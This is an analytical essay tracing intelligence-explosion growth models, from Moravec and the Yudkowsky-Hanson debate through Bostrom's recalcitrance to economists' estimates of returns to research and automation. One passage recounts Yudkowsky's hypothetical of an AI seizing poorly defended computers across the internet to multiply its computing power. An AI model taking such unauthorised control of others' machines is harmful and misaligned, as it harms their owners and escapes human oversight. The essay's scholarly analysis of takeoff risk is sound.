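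The singularity returns when V = W². Moravec justified the square by assuming that each computer's speed and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, so total computing power rises with the square of knowledge. With the steady human contribution included, the solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. He was surprised that the cases between V = W and V = W² were not tame. In these equations, the seemingly minor assumption that the world builds more computers as it learns more changes the result from an exponential to a singularity.

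He found the cases between these two hard to analyse. They are much easier without the constant human contribution. If V = W^q, then dW/dt = W^q, which is the growth equation with exponent q, so the threshold is at q = 1. Moravec (2003) worked this out four years later in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*.

### Which link fits Moore's law?

Sandberg found in his survey that many growth models produce explosions once they include increasing returns, so he thought the important question was whether a model strongly connected to reality would produce one. Solomonoff's and Moravec's models are weak by that standard, because both men assumed the link between research and speed without measuring it. In Solomonoff's equations, a year of work by a community of a given size cuts costs by the same percentage however advanced computers already are. The same is true of Moravec's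 V = exp(W). Neither model has a term that makes research harder as it advances, so the difficulty parameter β is zero in both.

Moravec's weaker links allow for rising difficulty. With V = W², each doubling of speed takes 1.41 times as much new knowledge as the last, and with V = W it takes twice as much, which is the break-even row in the table above. If knowledge is the sum of all research done so far, the exponent q is the number of doublings of speed that each doubling of cumulative research produces, which is the definition of r, the returns to research. So V = W means r = 1 and V = W² means r = 2. Moravec had found that the outcome changes at r = 1, but had no estimate of r itself.

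The history of computing offers a way to estimate the link between V and W. Moravec assumed that an essentially constant number of people produced Moore's law, and if so, only V = exp(W) fits. Under V = W², a constant staff would have produced quadratic growth, with each doubling taking longer than the one before. But if the research staff also grew exponentially, V = W², V = W and even weaker links all fit an exponential Moore's law.

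Ord notes that sustaining Moore's law has required more and more labour and capital. This counts against V = exp(W) and the four-year and 11-year countdowns, all of which treat every doubling as equally hard. It doesn't rule out a singularity, because r could still be above 1. Checking this would require comparing the growth of research effort with the growth in computer speed, using the kind of figures Hanson asked the mailing list for in 1998.

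## The Yudkowsky-Hanson debate and Bostrom's equation, 2008 to 2018

Ten years after Hanson asked the mailing list for figures, he and Yudkowsky resumed the argument at much greater length on a blog they shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and their comments on them. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.) By 2008 Yudkowsky found his old question about computers doing computer research "horrifyingly naive", and he cared more about better-designed minds than about faster ones. But he kept the question's central idea, that the future contains a feedback loop the past lacked.

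### Fizzle or explode

Yudkowsky's December 2008 post "Hard Takeoff" begins with the example of a bond that pays m dollars a year. If the owner spends the payments, the total received after t years is y = mt, a straight line. If the owner reinvests every payment in more bonds, the payments grow with the total, which gives dy/dt = my and exponential growth. Yudkowsky generalized this by replacing y = f(t), the curve a process followed while something constant drove it, with dy/dt = f(y), in which the process's own output drives it.

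Under this recipe, a past trend that grew like t^p becomes a loop with growth exponent p. A linear trend (p = 1) becomes exponential growth, and a quadratic trend (p = 2) becomes growth that reaches infinity in finite time.

Yudkowsky thought past progress had been at least linear. Under roughly constant pressure from natural selection, brains had improved at a steady or slightly rising rate. Human brains, which had barely changed for ten thousand years, had then produced exponential or faster growth in technology. If an AI could redesign its own mind, its technology would also improve the intelligence that produced it. He expected this feedback either to peter out quickly or to cause explosive growth. Anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow range he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole".

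Yudkowsky gave examples of self-improvement that soon stopped. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, can optimize itself once and run perhaps 50% faster, but it gains nothing from a second pass. Eurisko, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes and then stalled.

Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could calculate the path of a takeoff. He expected sudden insights, bottlenecks and windfalls, and thought feedback would amplify every irregularity. In one example of a windfall, an AI would need fifty years to make the improvements it already has in mind. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet and gets 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the improvements take five years instead of fifty. Such a windfall raises k in the growth equation but doesn't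 change p. Yudkowsky counted the AI as "flatlined" before the windfall, even if it would have exploded eventually, so his claim is about pace as well as the shape of the curve.

### How narrow is the keyhole?

Growth is exactly exponential only if p is exactly 1, but people can keep up with growth at other values of p, because the pace also depends on k. Suppose a self-improving system starts out improving by 3% a year, about as fast as a healthy economy grows. With p = 1.05, it reaches a singularity after about 670 years. Its growth rate after a century is 3.5%, compared with 2.6% if p = 0.95. Any p in the wide range from 0 to 1.33 keeps the growth rate below 6% for fifty years.

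The keyhole is narrow only if the loop starts fast. If the initial growth rate is 100% a year, that rate doubles within fifty years unless p is below about 1.01, and even plain exponential growth multiplies A by 2.7 every year. A fast start can also matter more than the exponent. If a system doubles in its first three days and p is only 0.5, its growth rate falls from the beginning, yet after a year A is about 2,600 times its starting level.

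Yudkowsky stressed that his argument joined a whole chain of equations into a loop, running from the design of the brain through knowledge to practical results. Such a loop doesn't guarantee an extreme outcome either. If each level improves at a rate proportional to the level that feeds it, and the last feeds the first, the chain settles into exponential growth at the geometric mean of the proportionality constants. Explosive growth requires a stronger assumption, such as levels that multiply each other's effects.

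Three days after "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky himself wrote that someone who invests 0.1% of all earnings, including the interest, has a sustained feedback loop, but one that takes a long time to have a noticeable effect. He then asked how much Moore's law would speed up if Intel gave its engineers computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that chips would double in speed about every 17 months instead of every 18.

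That guess implies that the elasticity of research pace with respect to computer speed is roughly 0.012, because ten years of doublings make computers about 100 times faster while the pace of research rises by about 6%. If that elasticity stayed constant, and a given research effort kept producing the same percentage improvement, chip speed would follow the growth equation with p = 1.012, and the singularity would be about 180 years away. Yudkowsky's own estimate therefore puts the chip industry of 2008 well inside the keyhole.

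He contrasted this with engineers who are themselves software running on the chips they design. Faster chips speed up all of their work, so the elasticity is 1, and chips from six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times faster. His equation for this case, dy/dt = e^y, is the one Moravec had written in 1999, with the same singularity. Yudkowsky said that the scenario was unrealistic and only illustrated what a strong feedback loop does. Hanson asked where the line was between a "tremendous" influence and a "fractional" one. There seems to be no line, since the elasticity could be anywhere between 0.012 and 1 if an AI did part of the engineers' work.

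Readers of "Hard Takeoff" had already made similar objections. One pointed out that m in dy/dt = my can take any value, with no boundary between fast and slow, and asked why Yudkowsky didn't estimate m. Another said that if no mathematics could predict the trajectory, Yudkowsky should admit that he didn't know what would happen. This reader argued that Yudkowsky couldn't then rule out a takeoff of six months while allowing one of a day.

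Yudkowsky replied that these were different problems. Astronomers can work out the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing its exact path. Likewise, he argued, the speeds that humans experience as moderate are a small part of all possible speeds, so an AI would probably be too slow to matter or too fast to follow. In a later post, he calculated that a chip running at two billion steps a second performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century, and he called this whole range a narrow window.

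The distinction is fair, but the reply changes the argument. The keyhole was originally a narrow range of laws of diminishing returns, which concerns p, but it is now a narrow range of durations, which also depends on k. How narrow that range is depends entirely on which durations seemed likely beforehand. Yudkowsky compared a week with the scale from the Planck time, the shortest interval with a meaning in physics, to the age of the universe. If every factor of ten on that scale is equally likely, a takeoff has about a 6% chance of lasting between a week and a century. But the same assumption gives most of the probability to takeoffs shorter than a second. He conceded that this was "a pretty naive version of the timescale story".

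The reader who had asked about six months replied that an AI starts out tied to the human timescale, because people do the work of improving it, perhaps for many years, and later build parts for it. This argument is the better guide to the early stages. So far, the partial automation of research at Anthropic has led to neither a flatline nor an explosion. But people still closely supervise most of the research, so the loop that Yudkowsky described hasn't closed, and the experience so far doesn't show how fast the loop would run if it did.

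### Hanson's demand for familiar cases

Hanson's main complaint was that Yudkowsky's "recursion" had not passed any test on a well-understood topic, whereas hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking economists' growth models against data. New abstractions are very easy to invent, he wrote in "Test Near, Apply Far", so people should try them where they know a lot before applying them to the distant future. Someone who doubts that prediction markets work, for example, should test them on topics with many similar forecasts that come due soon.

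Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only abstractions that had worked before it arrived. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This limits Hanson's rule, but it gives no reason to trust any particular new abstraction, since those that would have failed were also untested at the time.

In his fuller answer, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint as "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky argued that several abstractions usually fit the same history. He gave three readings of Moore's law. Computing power might rise with time alone. Its growth might reflect investment that had grown even faster, which would be a sign of diminishing returns. Or it might depend on how much thinking the researchers had done. All three fit the past, but they imply different futures once the researchers are programs running on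 the chips. Under the first reading nothing changes, while under the third progress explodes if each doubling takes the same amount of thinking. Under the second, either could happen, depending on how much faster investment had grown.

Hanson pointed to his own 1998 model of an economy with machine workers. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had treated Moore's law as an outside input and left out minds that think faster than humans. Hanson replied that the simplest standard models combine the number of workers, their hours and their speed into a single quantity of labour. Yudkowsky thought the difference between more workers and faster workers was important. Someone with chips a hundred times faster can run a hundred times as many researchers, or the same researchers a hundred times as fast, and will choose whatever works best, so the gain is at least as large as from speed alone. In the economists'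 terms, λ can be well below 1 for extra researchers and still be 1 for faster ones. This argument holds as long as everything else the researchers need, such as experiments and factories, speeds up too.

Hanson answered the keyhole argument in "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans", named after the sales forecasts of internet start-ups, which stayed flat for a while and then shot up. He imagined a firm that surveys many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all produce either very slow or very fast growth. The firm concludes that it's a great investment, because even a 0.1% chance of the fast case would justify the cost. Hanson said investors should ignore this argument because very few million-dollar investments return billions. Explosive growth can therefore be rare even if half of the possible models produce it.

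Yudkowsky replied that Microsoft and Google do exist, and that the things that hold companies back, such as poor incentives, bureaucracy and regulation, wouldn't apply inside a single mind. He asked what argument there was for a more fundamental kind of diminishing returns. Hanson answered that people make the easiest improvements first. A single mind would do the same if it could tell easy improvements from hard ones. But this shows only that β is above zero. For p to fall below 1, β has to be large enough, and neither man had an estimate of it.

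### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the dispute into a research problem. He identified the main issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra thinking capacity an AI gains each time it uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms. The AI can then use that extra capacity to make further improvements.

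Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in the pile of uranium and graphite led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction grew slowly, doubling every two minutes, because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had been enough on their own to produce 1.0006 new neutrons for each one, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

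So the same return per round can produce growth at speeds 1,200 times apart, depending on how long one round takes (the generation time). Yudkowsky used the example to warn that a small change in a system can leave people no time to react, but it also shows that growth can be slow even when the return is above 1. A constant multiplication factor above 1, as in the analogy, gives exponential growth, which is p = 1 in the growth equation, however large the factor. For p to be above 1, the rounds have to get shorter or the return per round has to rise as the system improves.

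Yudkowsky described three positions in terms of this factor.

- In the "intelligence fizzle", the return is well below 1 because each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more work. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work gets back 6.908 units (the natural logarithm of 1,000). If it adds those to its investment, it gets 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- In the "intelligence combustion", the return is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI gradually takes over more of the work, and growth speeds up without a sudden break. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.
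- In the "intelligence explosion", which is the view he defended, the return is far above 1, and the AI can reinvest at once, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

His main evidence for the third position was human evolution. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans can do vastly more. If selection pressure stayed roughly constant, the returns hadn't diminished much by the time evolution reached human intelligence.

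In the notation of this literature, that is a claim about r. When research effort is constant, technology grows like t^r, so steady progress means r = 1 and accelerating progress means r is above 1. The evolutionary record would therefore put r at or above the threshold of 1, but only if one can define steady progress in intelligence, and fossils provide no scale for measuring it. Hanson had already objected in 2008 that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky had acknowledged that selection on brain-related genes was stronger in the human line, though not a thousand times stronger. The record is decent evidence that evolution's progress on intelligence didn't stall before it reached humans. It is much weaker evidence about engineers, who search for improvements differently, or about minds beyond the human level.

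Chess seems to support the fizzle, because each doubling of a fixed program's computing power adds about the same amount to how far it looks ahead and to its rating. But ratings are logarithmic, so each doubling also multiplies the odds of winning by about the same factor. Yudkowsky noted that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, which suggests that running a fixed program on bigger machines understates what research can do. No chess program in this record designed its successor, so chess can show how much computing power or human research improves play, but not how much stronger play would help in designing better chess programs.

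Moore's law was as ambiguous as it had been in 2008. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. This partly met Hanson's earlier request. Fermi could predict that his pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers because he understood neutrons. Yudkowsky didn't expect such precision about AI, but he hoped the evidence could at least distinguish a fizzle from an explosion.

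### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the issue into a formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, works through the formula as a differential equation. With A for the level of intelligence, O for optimization power and R for recalcitrance, which can change with A, it is

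dA/dt = cO/R(A)

where c is a constant. At first O comes mostly from the human developers. As the system improves, its own work comes to dwarf theirs. If intelligence is simply the ability to do this work, O can then be replaced by A, which leaves dA/dt = cA/R(A).

If recalcitrance is constant, the growth rate is constant and A rises exponentially. Bostrom's other case has recalcitrance falling as 1/A. Dividing by 1/A is the same as multiplying by A, so

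dA/dt = cA²

with the solution A = A₀/(1 − cA₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/(cA₀). Hoffman adds a case in which recalcitrance rises in proportion to A. The two cancel, and A grows along a straight line. In general, recalcitrance that changes like A^(1−p) gives the growth equation with exponent p.

The names of these cases can mislead because recalcitrance is the work needed to add a unit of intelligence, not to double it. When recalcitrance is constant, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, which is r = 1, the break-even case. "Falling" recalcitrance need not mean that doublings get easier. If it falls as 1/A, every doubling takes the same amount of work, an assumption Solomonoff and Moravec had made without naming it.

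Nobody can observe recalcitrance directly. It is calculated by dividing effort by progress, so someone who knows only the progress can choose a recalcitrance to fit any account of it. Saying that an AI improved quickly because its recalcitrance was low, or stalled because it was high, therefore explains nothing. Suppose that A has doubled every two years for decades, and that AI then takes over all the research, starting at the human researchers' final level of effort.

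| Past research effort | Implied recalcitrance | After AI takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Falls as 1/A | Infinite after 2.9 years |
| Doubled with each doubling of A | Constant | Still doubles every two years |
| Quadrupled with each doubling of A | Rises with A | Grows along a straight line |

The record of A is identical in all three rows, but the record of effort differs. If someone measures effort independently, the formula can yield a testable prediction; otherwise, "recalcitrance" is another name for the exponent that the argument is supposed to establish.

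Bostrom mentioned Moore's law in a footnote as a possible example of falling recalcitrance, but noted that spending on chip development seemed to have risen. Hoffman thinks this leaves the case far from clear. He points to Wright's law, by which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If production grows exponentially, Wright's law predicts the same steady fall in costs as Moore's law, with growing effort as the cause. Nagy and colleagues, whom he cites, found in 2013 that production in a variety of industries doubled faster than costs halved, so each halving of costs took more than one doubling of production. If cumulative production were a fair stand-in for cumulative research, r would be below 1 and there would be no explosion. But a factory can double its output without doubling its research, so the comparison could easily understate r.

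### A forum exercise and a lower threshold

In 2018 a theoretical computer scientist posted a short exercise to an online forum to work out what assumptions an intelligence explosion requires. In the exercise, research W accumulates at a rate equal to the system's intelligence A, and A is a function of W. This is Moravec's model without the human contribution. If A = W^r, the exponent r represents the returns to research.

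With r = 1, intelligence grows exponentially, and its value has more than 300 digits after 1,000 steps. With r = 2/3 it grows as the square of time, and with r = ½ it grows linearly. If intelligence is only the logarithm of research, it is still below 17 after a million steps. Since any r below 1 rules out even exponential growth, the author concluded that an intelligence explosion would happen only if designing intelligence were one of the rare tasks without diminishing returns, and thought this unlikely.

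Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, disputed the idea that r = 1, where doubling the research doubles intelligence, is an extreme case. If each clever trick instead makes a system 10% more efficient, each doubling takes the same amount of work, and the returns are far higher than r = 1. He thought this assumption was about as natural, and more common in practice. In semiconductors, he said, research spending had grown exponentially but considerably more slowly than performance, which would put r above 1. The author agreed that gains that multiply made strong feedback more plausible than he had thought. Christiano was cautious about other industries because the data he had in mind recorded performance but not the research behind it.

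His other objection was that the exercise holds the number of computers fixed. In a more typical growth model, output depends on technology and capital, such as computers, and some of the output goes into building more capital. Suppose output is A·K^b, where K is the stock of machines and A = W^r as before. If output is split equally between research and new machines, the two grow together, and both follow a growth equation with exponent r + b. Growth is therefore explosive if r + b is greater than 1. Hoffman had found the same condition for an AI that divides its effort between improving its software and earning money for hardware.

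If twice as many machines produce twice as much, b is 1 and any r above zero is enough for a singularity. For example, let A, K and W all start at 1, and let a year's output at the starting level equal the starting stock of machines. With r = ½ and a fixed number of machines, a system that only does research triples its intelligence in four years. If it splits its output between research and machines, its intelligence in the model becomes infinite, also in four years.

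This lower threshold depends on b as much as the original one depended on r. If b is 0.7 because some scarce inputs can't be expanded, r has to be above 0.3. This is Kremer's condition for early farmers, with the scarce inputs in place of land. Machines also use up raw materials and take time to build, so Christiano expected that an explosion relying on them might take years rather than weeks.

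## The economists' model: ideas get harder to find

Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano argued about diminishing returns without a measured value for them. Economists had begun working on the same problem in the 1990s because a leading model of technological progress made a plainly false prediction.

The model came from the economist Paul Romer, who in 1990 started from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, so each discovery helps every later researcher. With A for technology and L for the number of researchers, his assumption was

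dA/dt = δLA

where δ is a constant. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δL. A fixed research staff therefore produces exponential growth forever, and a staff twice as large makes technology grow twice as fast.

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized countries contradicts Romer's growth equation. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, gives the American figures. Income per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994. The share of workers doing research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, so under Romer's equation growth should have risen from about 2% to over 6%. Instead it fell from 2.2% in the 1950s and 1960s to 1.74% after 1970.

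### Jones's equation, term by term

Jones kept Romer's equation but put an exponent on each input. In the notation that later papers use, it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

The term L^λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a given year. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.41 times as much.

The exponent in A^(1−β) reflects two opposing effects. Old discoveries are tools for making new ones, which raises the exponent, but people tend to make the easiest discoveries first, which lowers it. Romer's model has β = 0. At β = 1 the two effects cancel, and a research staff of a given size adds the same amount to A every year, however advanced the technology. When β is above 1, even the absolute yearly gain shrinks as A rises.

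Dividing by A again gives the growth rate g:

g = δL^λ / A^β

If the staff never grows, the top of this fraction is constant while the bottom keeps rising, so growth slows. In this case Jones's equation is the growth equation with p = 1−β, which is below 1 for any positive β. Growth that starts at a rate of g₀ falls to g₀/(1 + βg₀t) after t years. If β = 1 and growth starts at 2% a year, it takes 50 years to fall to 1% and another 100 to fall to 0.5%. Technology keeps improving, but each doubling takes the same staff longer than the last.

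Now let the staff grow at a rate n. The top of the fraction grows at λn and the bottom at βg. For g to stay constant, the two have to be equal, which gives

g = λn/β

The growth rate g moves towards this value from either side. If g is too high, A^β grows faster than L^λ and g falls, and if g is too low the opposite happens. Economists call the result a balanced growth path, meaning that all quantities grow at constant rates.

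The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research, so the formula is g = rn. Each doubling of research effort produces r doublings of technology. On a balanced growth path, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it is fairly easy to estimate without measuring λ and β separately.

The number of researchers doesn't appear in the formula. If a country permanently doubles its researchers, growth jumps and then drifts back to rn, and technology ends up 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have been. Since the number of researchers can't outgrow the population forever, long-run growth depends on population growth, as Jones has stressed in later work. Models of this kind are called "semi-endogenous" because research inside the model produces the progress, but factors outside the model determine its long-run pace.

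### Counting the researchers

The best-known measurements are in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper published in 2020. They define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. This ratio is constant in Romer's equation, but in Jones's equation with λ = 1 it equals δ/A^β, which falls as technology advances.

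The economists count researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of men with a college degree. This gives the number of skilled people the budget could hire. Without this step, research productivity would seem to fall whenever wages rose. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they earn less.

For computer chips, A is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years, or 35% a year as a continuous rate. Bloom and colleagues added up the relevant research at 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and found that it rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Progress was no faster at the end, so research productivity had fallen by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. Hanson had asked the mailing list for figures like these in 1998, and they count heavily against the early models in which every doubling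 takes the same amount of work. Under those models, 18 times the research would have made transistor counts double every 40 days by 2014.

For the whole US economy, A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has declined, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. It halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep growth steady.

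β is the rate at which research productivity falls, divided by the growth rate of the technology. If λ = 1, then r = 1/β.

| Case | Rise in research effort | Research productivity, yearly change | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, seed research, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
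| Wheat, seeds and crop protection, 1969–2009 | 2-fold | −3.3% | 3.7 | 0.27 |
| Listed US firms, by sales, three decades | 3.8-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

The published version has a slightly higher figure for the economy, which Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* quotes as r = 0.32. Epoch's own replication gives 0.25. Most of the gap between these values and Kremer's r of 2 comes from counting researchers instead of people.

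Cotton is an exception among the crops if pesticide and herbicide research counts as part of the effort, with research productivity rising by 1.3% a year.

Medicine has no β in these estimates because life expectancy rises linearly rather than exponentially, but the pattern is similar. The number of new drugs approved each year in the US shows little trend, while research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over 1 in 2006. Cancer research had become more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s, though, which Bloom and colleagues take to mean that ideas in some areas may get easier to find before they get harder. A single β might then fit a young field poorly.

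The table also shows why falling research productivity is a poor guide to r. Productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the smallest β. Productivity falls at a rate of βg, so it can fall quickly either because ideas get harder to find quickly (a high β) or because technology improves quickly (a high g). In chips, the cause was a high g. Each doubling of transistor numbers took only about 15% more research than the one before, whereas each doubling of the economy's technology would take more than ten times as much as the one before. Some of this contrast comes from the choice of units, since nobody would expect twice as many transistors to be worth twice as much to the economy.

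### Objections to the measurements

Before this work, economists could defend Romer's assumption by arguing that a growing economy makes more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product might have stayed constant even as the total rose. That is why the work studied single products and firms. The defence explains the national figures only if research effort per product was flat, and for chips and seeds it clearly wasn't.

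A harder problem is deciding whose research to count. For chips, the narrowest count of relevant research gives an 8-fold rise and the broadest a 26-fold rise. Counting only Intel gives a 347-fold rise, mainly because Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Depending on the count, r for chips ranges from 2.6 to about 7, which is above 1 in every case.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes the Intel problem in general terms. In a new field, a narrow count of researchers starts near zero and grows much faster than a broad one, which makes r look low. Progress can also come from inputs that a count of researchers leaves out, such as better instruments, discoveries in neighbouring fields, or more computing power for experiments. If those inputs grew faster than the staff, the measured r is too high, because it attributes to researchers alone progress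 that the other inputs helped produce.

Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but the fall was partly due to electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't construct a data series covering all the research behind them. They reported the cases they trusted most. Erdil and colleagues found that often no available measure of research effort fits the data on progress significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect. Nobody believes that, so the data in those cases are too weak for us to learn much about r.

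Output is no easier to measure. Economists calculate total factor productivity growth by subtracting the contributions of inputs such as capital and labor from output growth, so the result depends on their estimates of each. For China after 1978, one set of official figures gives productivity growth of 3.6% a year, while an alternative reconstruction gives roughly zero.

These problems affect the size of β more than its sign, because measured research effort rose 18-fold and no plausible miscount could explain all of that rise. The miscount would also have to be large for the economy's r to reach 1, since research effort would have had to grow by about 1.5% a year instead of 4.3%.

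The most recent challenge accepts the trends but disputes their cause. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, point out that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth by assuming that the two rise together. Fort's team matched patents to census records for all US firms with employees, and examined the step from R&D to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. Patents per dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. When a firm raised its R&D spending by 1%, its patents rose by 0.26% at the start of the period and 0.48% at the end. The link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker didn't weaken. The decline was in the growth that patents don't account for.

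The team also objects that β is too flexible. If anyone may choose a new β for each industry and period, Jones's equation fits any combination of growth and research effort. The same complaint applied to Bostrom's recalcitrance, and the answer is again to estimate the value in one period and test it in another.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, because changes in patent law can alter their number and many ideas are never patented. But even if Fort and colleagues are right, the economy still gets less growth per researcher than it used to, so their finding doesn't raise r as a summary of the past. It does affect how well r applies to other settings. If regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms caused part of the slowdown, then β for the US economy partly reflects American institutions. An AI company improving its own software would face only some of those obstacles.

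### The tasks left to people

Jones's equation has a single research input, L. In practice research consists of many tasks, and machines take them over a few at a time. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. They begin with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which output Y depends on a list of tasks and machines do some of them:

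Y = A·K^b·N^(1−b)

Here K is the stock of machines, N is the number of workers and b is the share of tasks that machines do. More automation raises b and speeds up growth, because part of any extra output goes into building more machines.

Suppose machines also do a share a of the tasks in research, and the tasks combine in the same way. Better technology raises output, which pays for more machines, which do more research. In steady growth, the output formula requires technology to grow at 1−b times the rate of the machine stock, while Jones's equation makes it grow at a·r times that rate. If a·r is the larger, no steady path exists and growth accelerates without limit, so the condition for an explosion is

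a·r + b > 1

When machines do all of the research, the condition for explosive growth is Christiano's threshold, r + b > 1. If r is 0.3, as it is for the US economy, and the same share of tasks is automated in research as in production, growth becomes explosive once machines do about 77% of the tasks.

Zeira's model implies that growth and the share of income going to the owners of machines should both have risen as automation spread, but both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. To explain this stability, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggested that people may invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues suggest instead that tasks are poor substitutes for one another.

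The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. In Zeira's formula σ is 1, so enough machine work can make up for any shortage of human work. When σ is below 1, it can't, and the scarcer input limits output. Aghion and colleagues call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links". They connect them to William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy as spending shifts to the slow ones. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

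The effect on research can be large. Suppose σ = 0.5 and machines do 90% of research tasks at unlimited speed. All the human researchers move to the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks has ten times as many people as before. Total research input can't exceed 100 times what the same people managed without machines, or 10 times if σ is close to zero. A hundredfold increase in L would be dramatic, but it would happen only once. After that, the effective staff is fixed again and growth fades, as it does for any fixed staff when β is above zero.

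Progress can continue as long as automation does. With σ at 0.5 and machines plentiful, automating 5% of the remaining human tasks each year raises the limit by 10% a year. This has the same effect as expanding the research staff by 10% a year, and produces steady exponential growth. Aghion and colleagues work out a similar path for the production of goods. In their example, machines eventually do nearly every task, but workers still receive about two-thirds of all income because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

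They conclude that weak links can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research. The limit disappears if machines take over the last human task, or if people can reorganize research to do without it. Whether that happens depends on which tasks prove hard to automate, and estimates of r don't measure that. The evidence for a σ below 1 is also indirect. Stable growth in the twentieth century is consistent with weak links, but also with Acemoglu and Restrepo's account of new tasks.

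### Does falling research productivity rule out an explosion?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks diminishing returns are a strong reason to doubt the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving machines would soon become far more intelligent than people. That would require improvements to continue at a high rate over many rounds. But in many fields, each round has taken more research than the last, and Thorstad uses the 18-fold rise in chip research as an example. If AI research follows the same pattern, a self-improving machine will find its gains increasingly hard to repeat.

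This is a good objection to Solomonoff's model and to Moravec's first one, since β is zero in both. It also reasonably puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects AI research to be an exception to a pattern found in chips, seeds and drugs.

But the pattern describes progress per researcher, and the number of researchers need not stay fixed. Human researchers don't multiply when chips improve. If AI systems do the research, better AI means more research from the same computers. Epoch AI writes this as L = cA, with c for the stock of computing power. Putting it into Jones's equation gives

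dA/dt = δc^λ A^(1+λ−β)

so p is 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Research productivity falls all the way along this path, in proportion to 1/A^β, but research effort rises in proportion to A and can outweigh the fall. A positive β is therefore compatible with an explosion. What matters is whether β is smaller than λ.

Bloom and colleagues' table contains both outcomes. With the economy's β of 3.4 and λ = 1, p is −1.4, so each doubling takes more than five times as long as the one before, which supports Thorstad. With the β of 0.2 for chips, p is 1.8, and each doubling takes about 15% more work than the last. Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which every doubling takes the same work, reaches infinity in four years. Adding the extra 15% delays that only to 4.7 years. The chip figures therefore show ideas getting harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop the loop. However,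 transistor counts don't measure how fast a researcher thinks.

Epoch AI cautions that its model assumes thinking is the only input to research. If experiments also need a lot of computing power, an explosion is harder to achieve than the condition r > 1 implies.

Research effort could also grow quickly without any feedback. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note that global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work that AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Part of that growth comes from companies buying more computers. They argue that once AI does a large share of research, a century of technological progress could take less than a decade.

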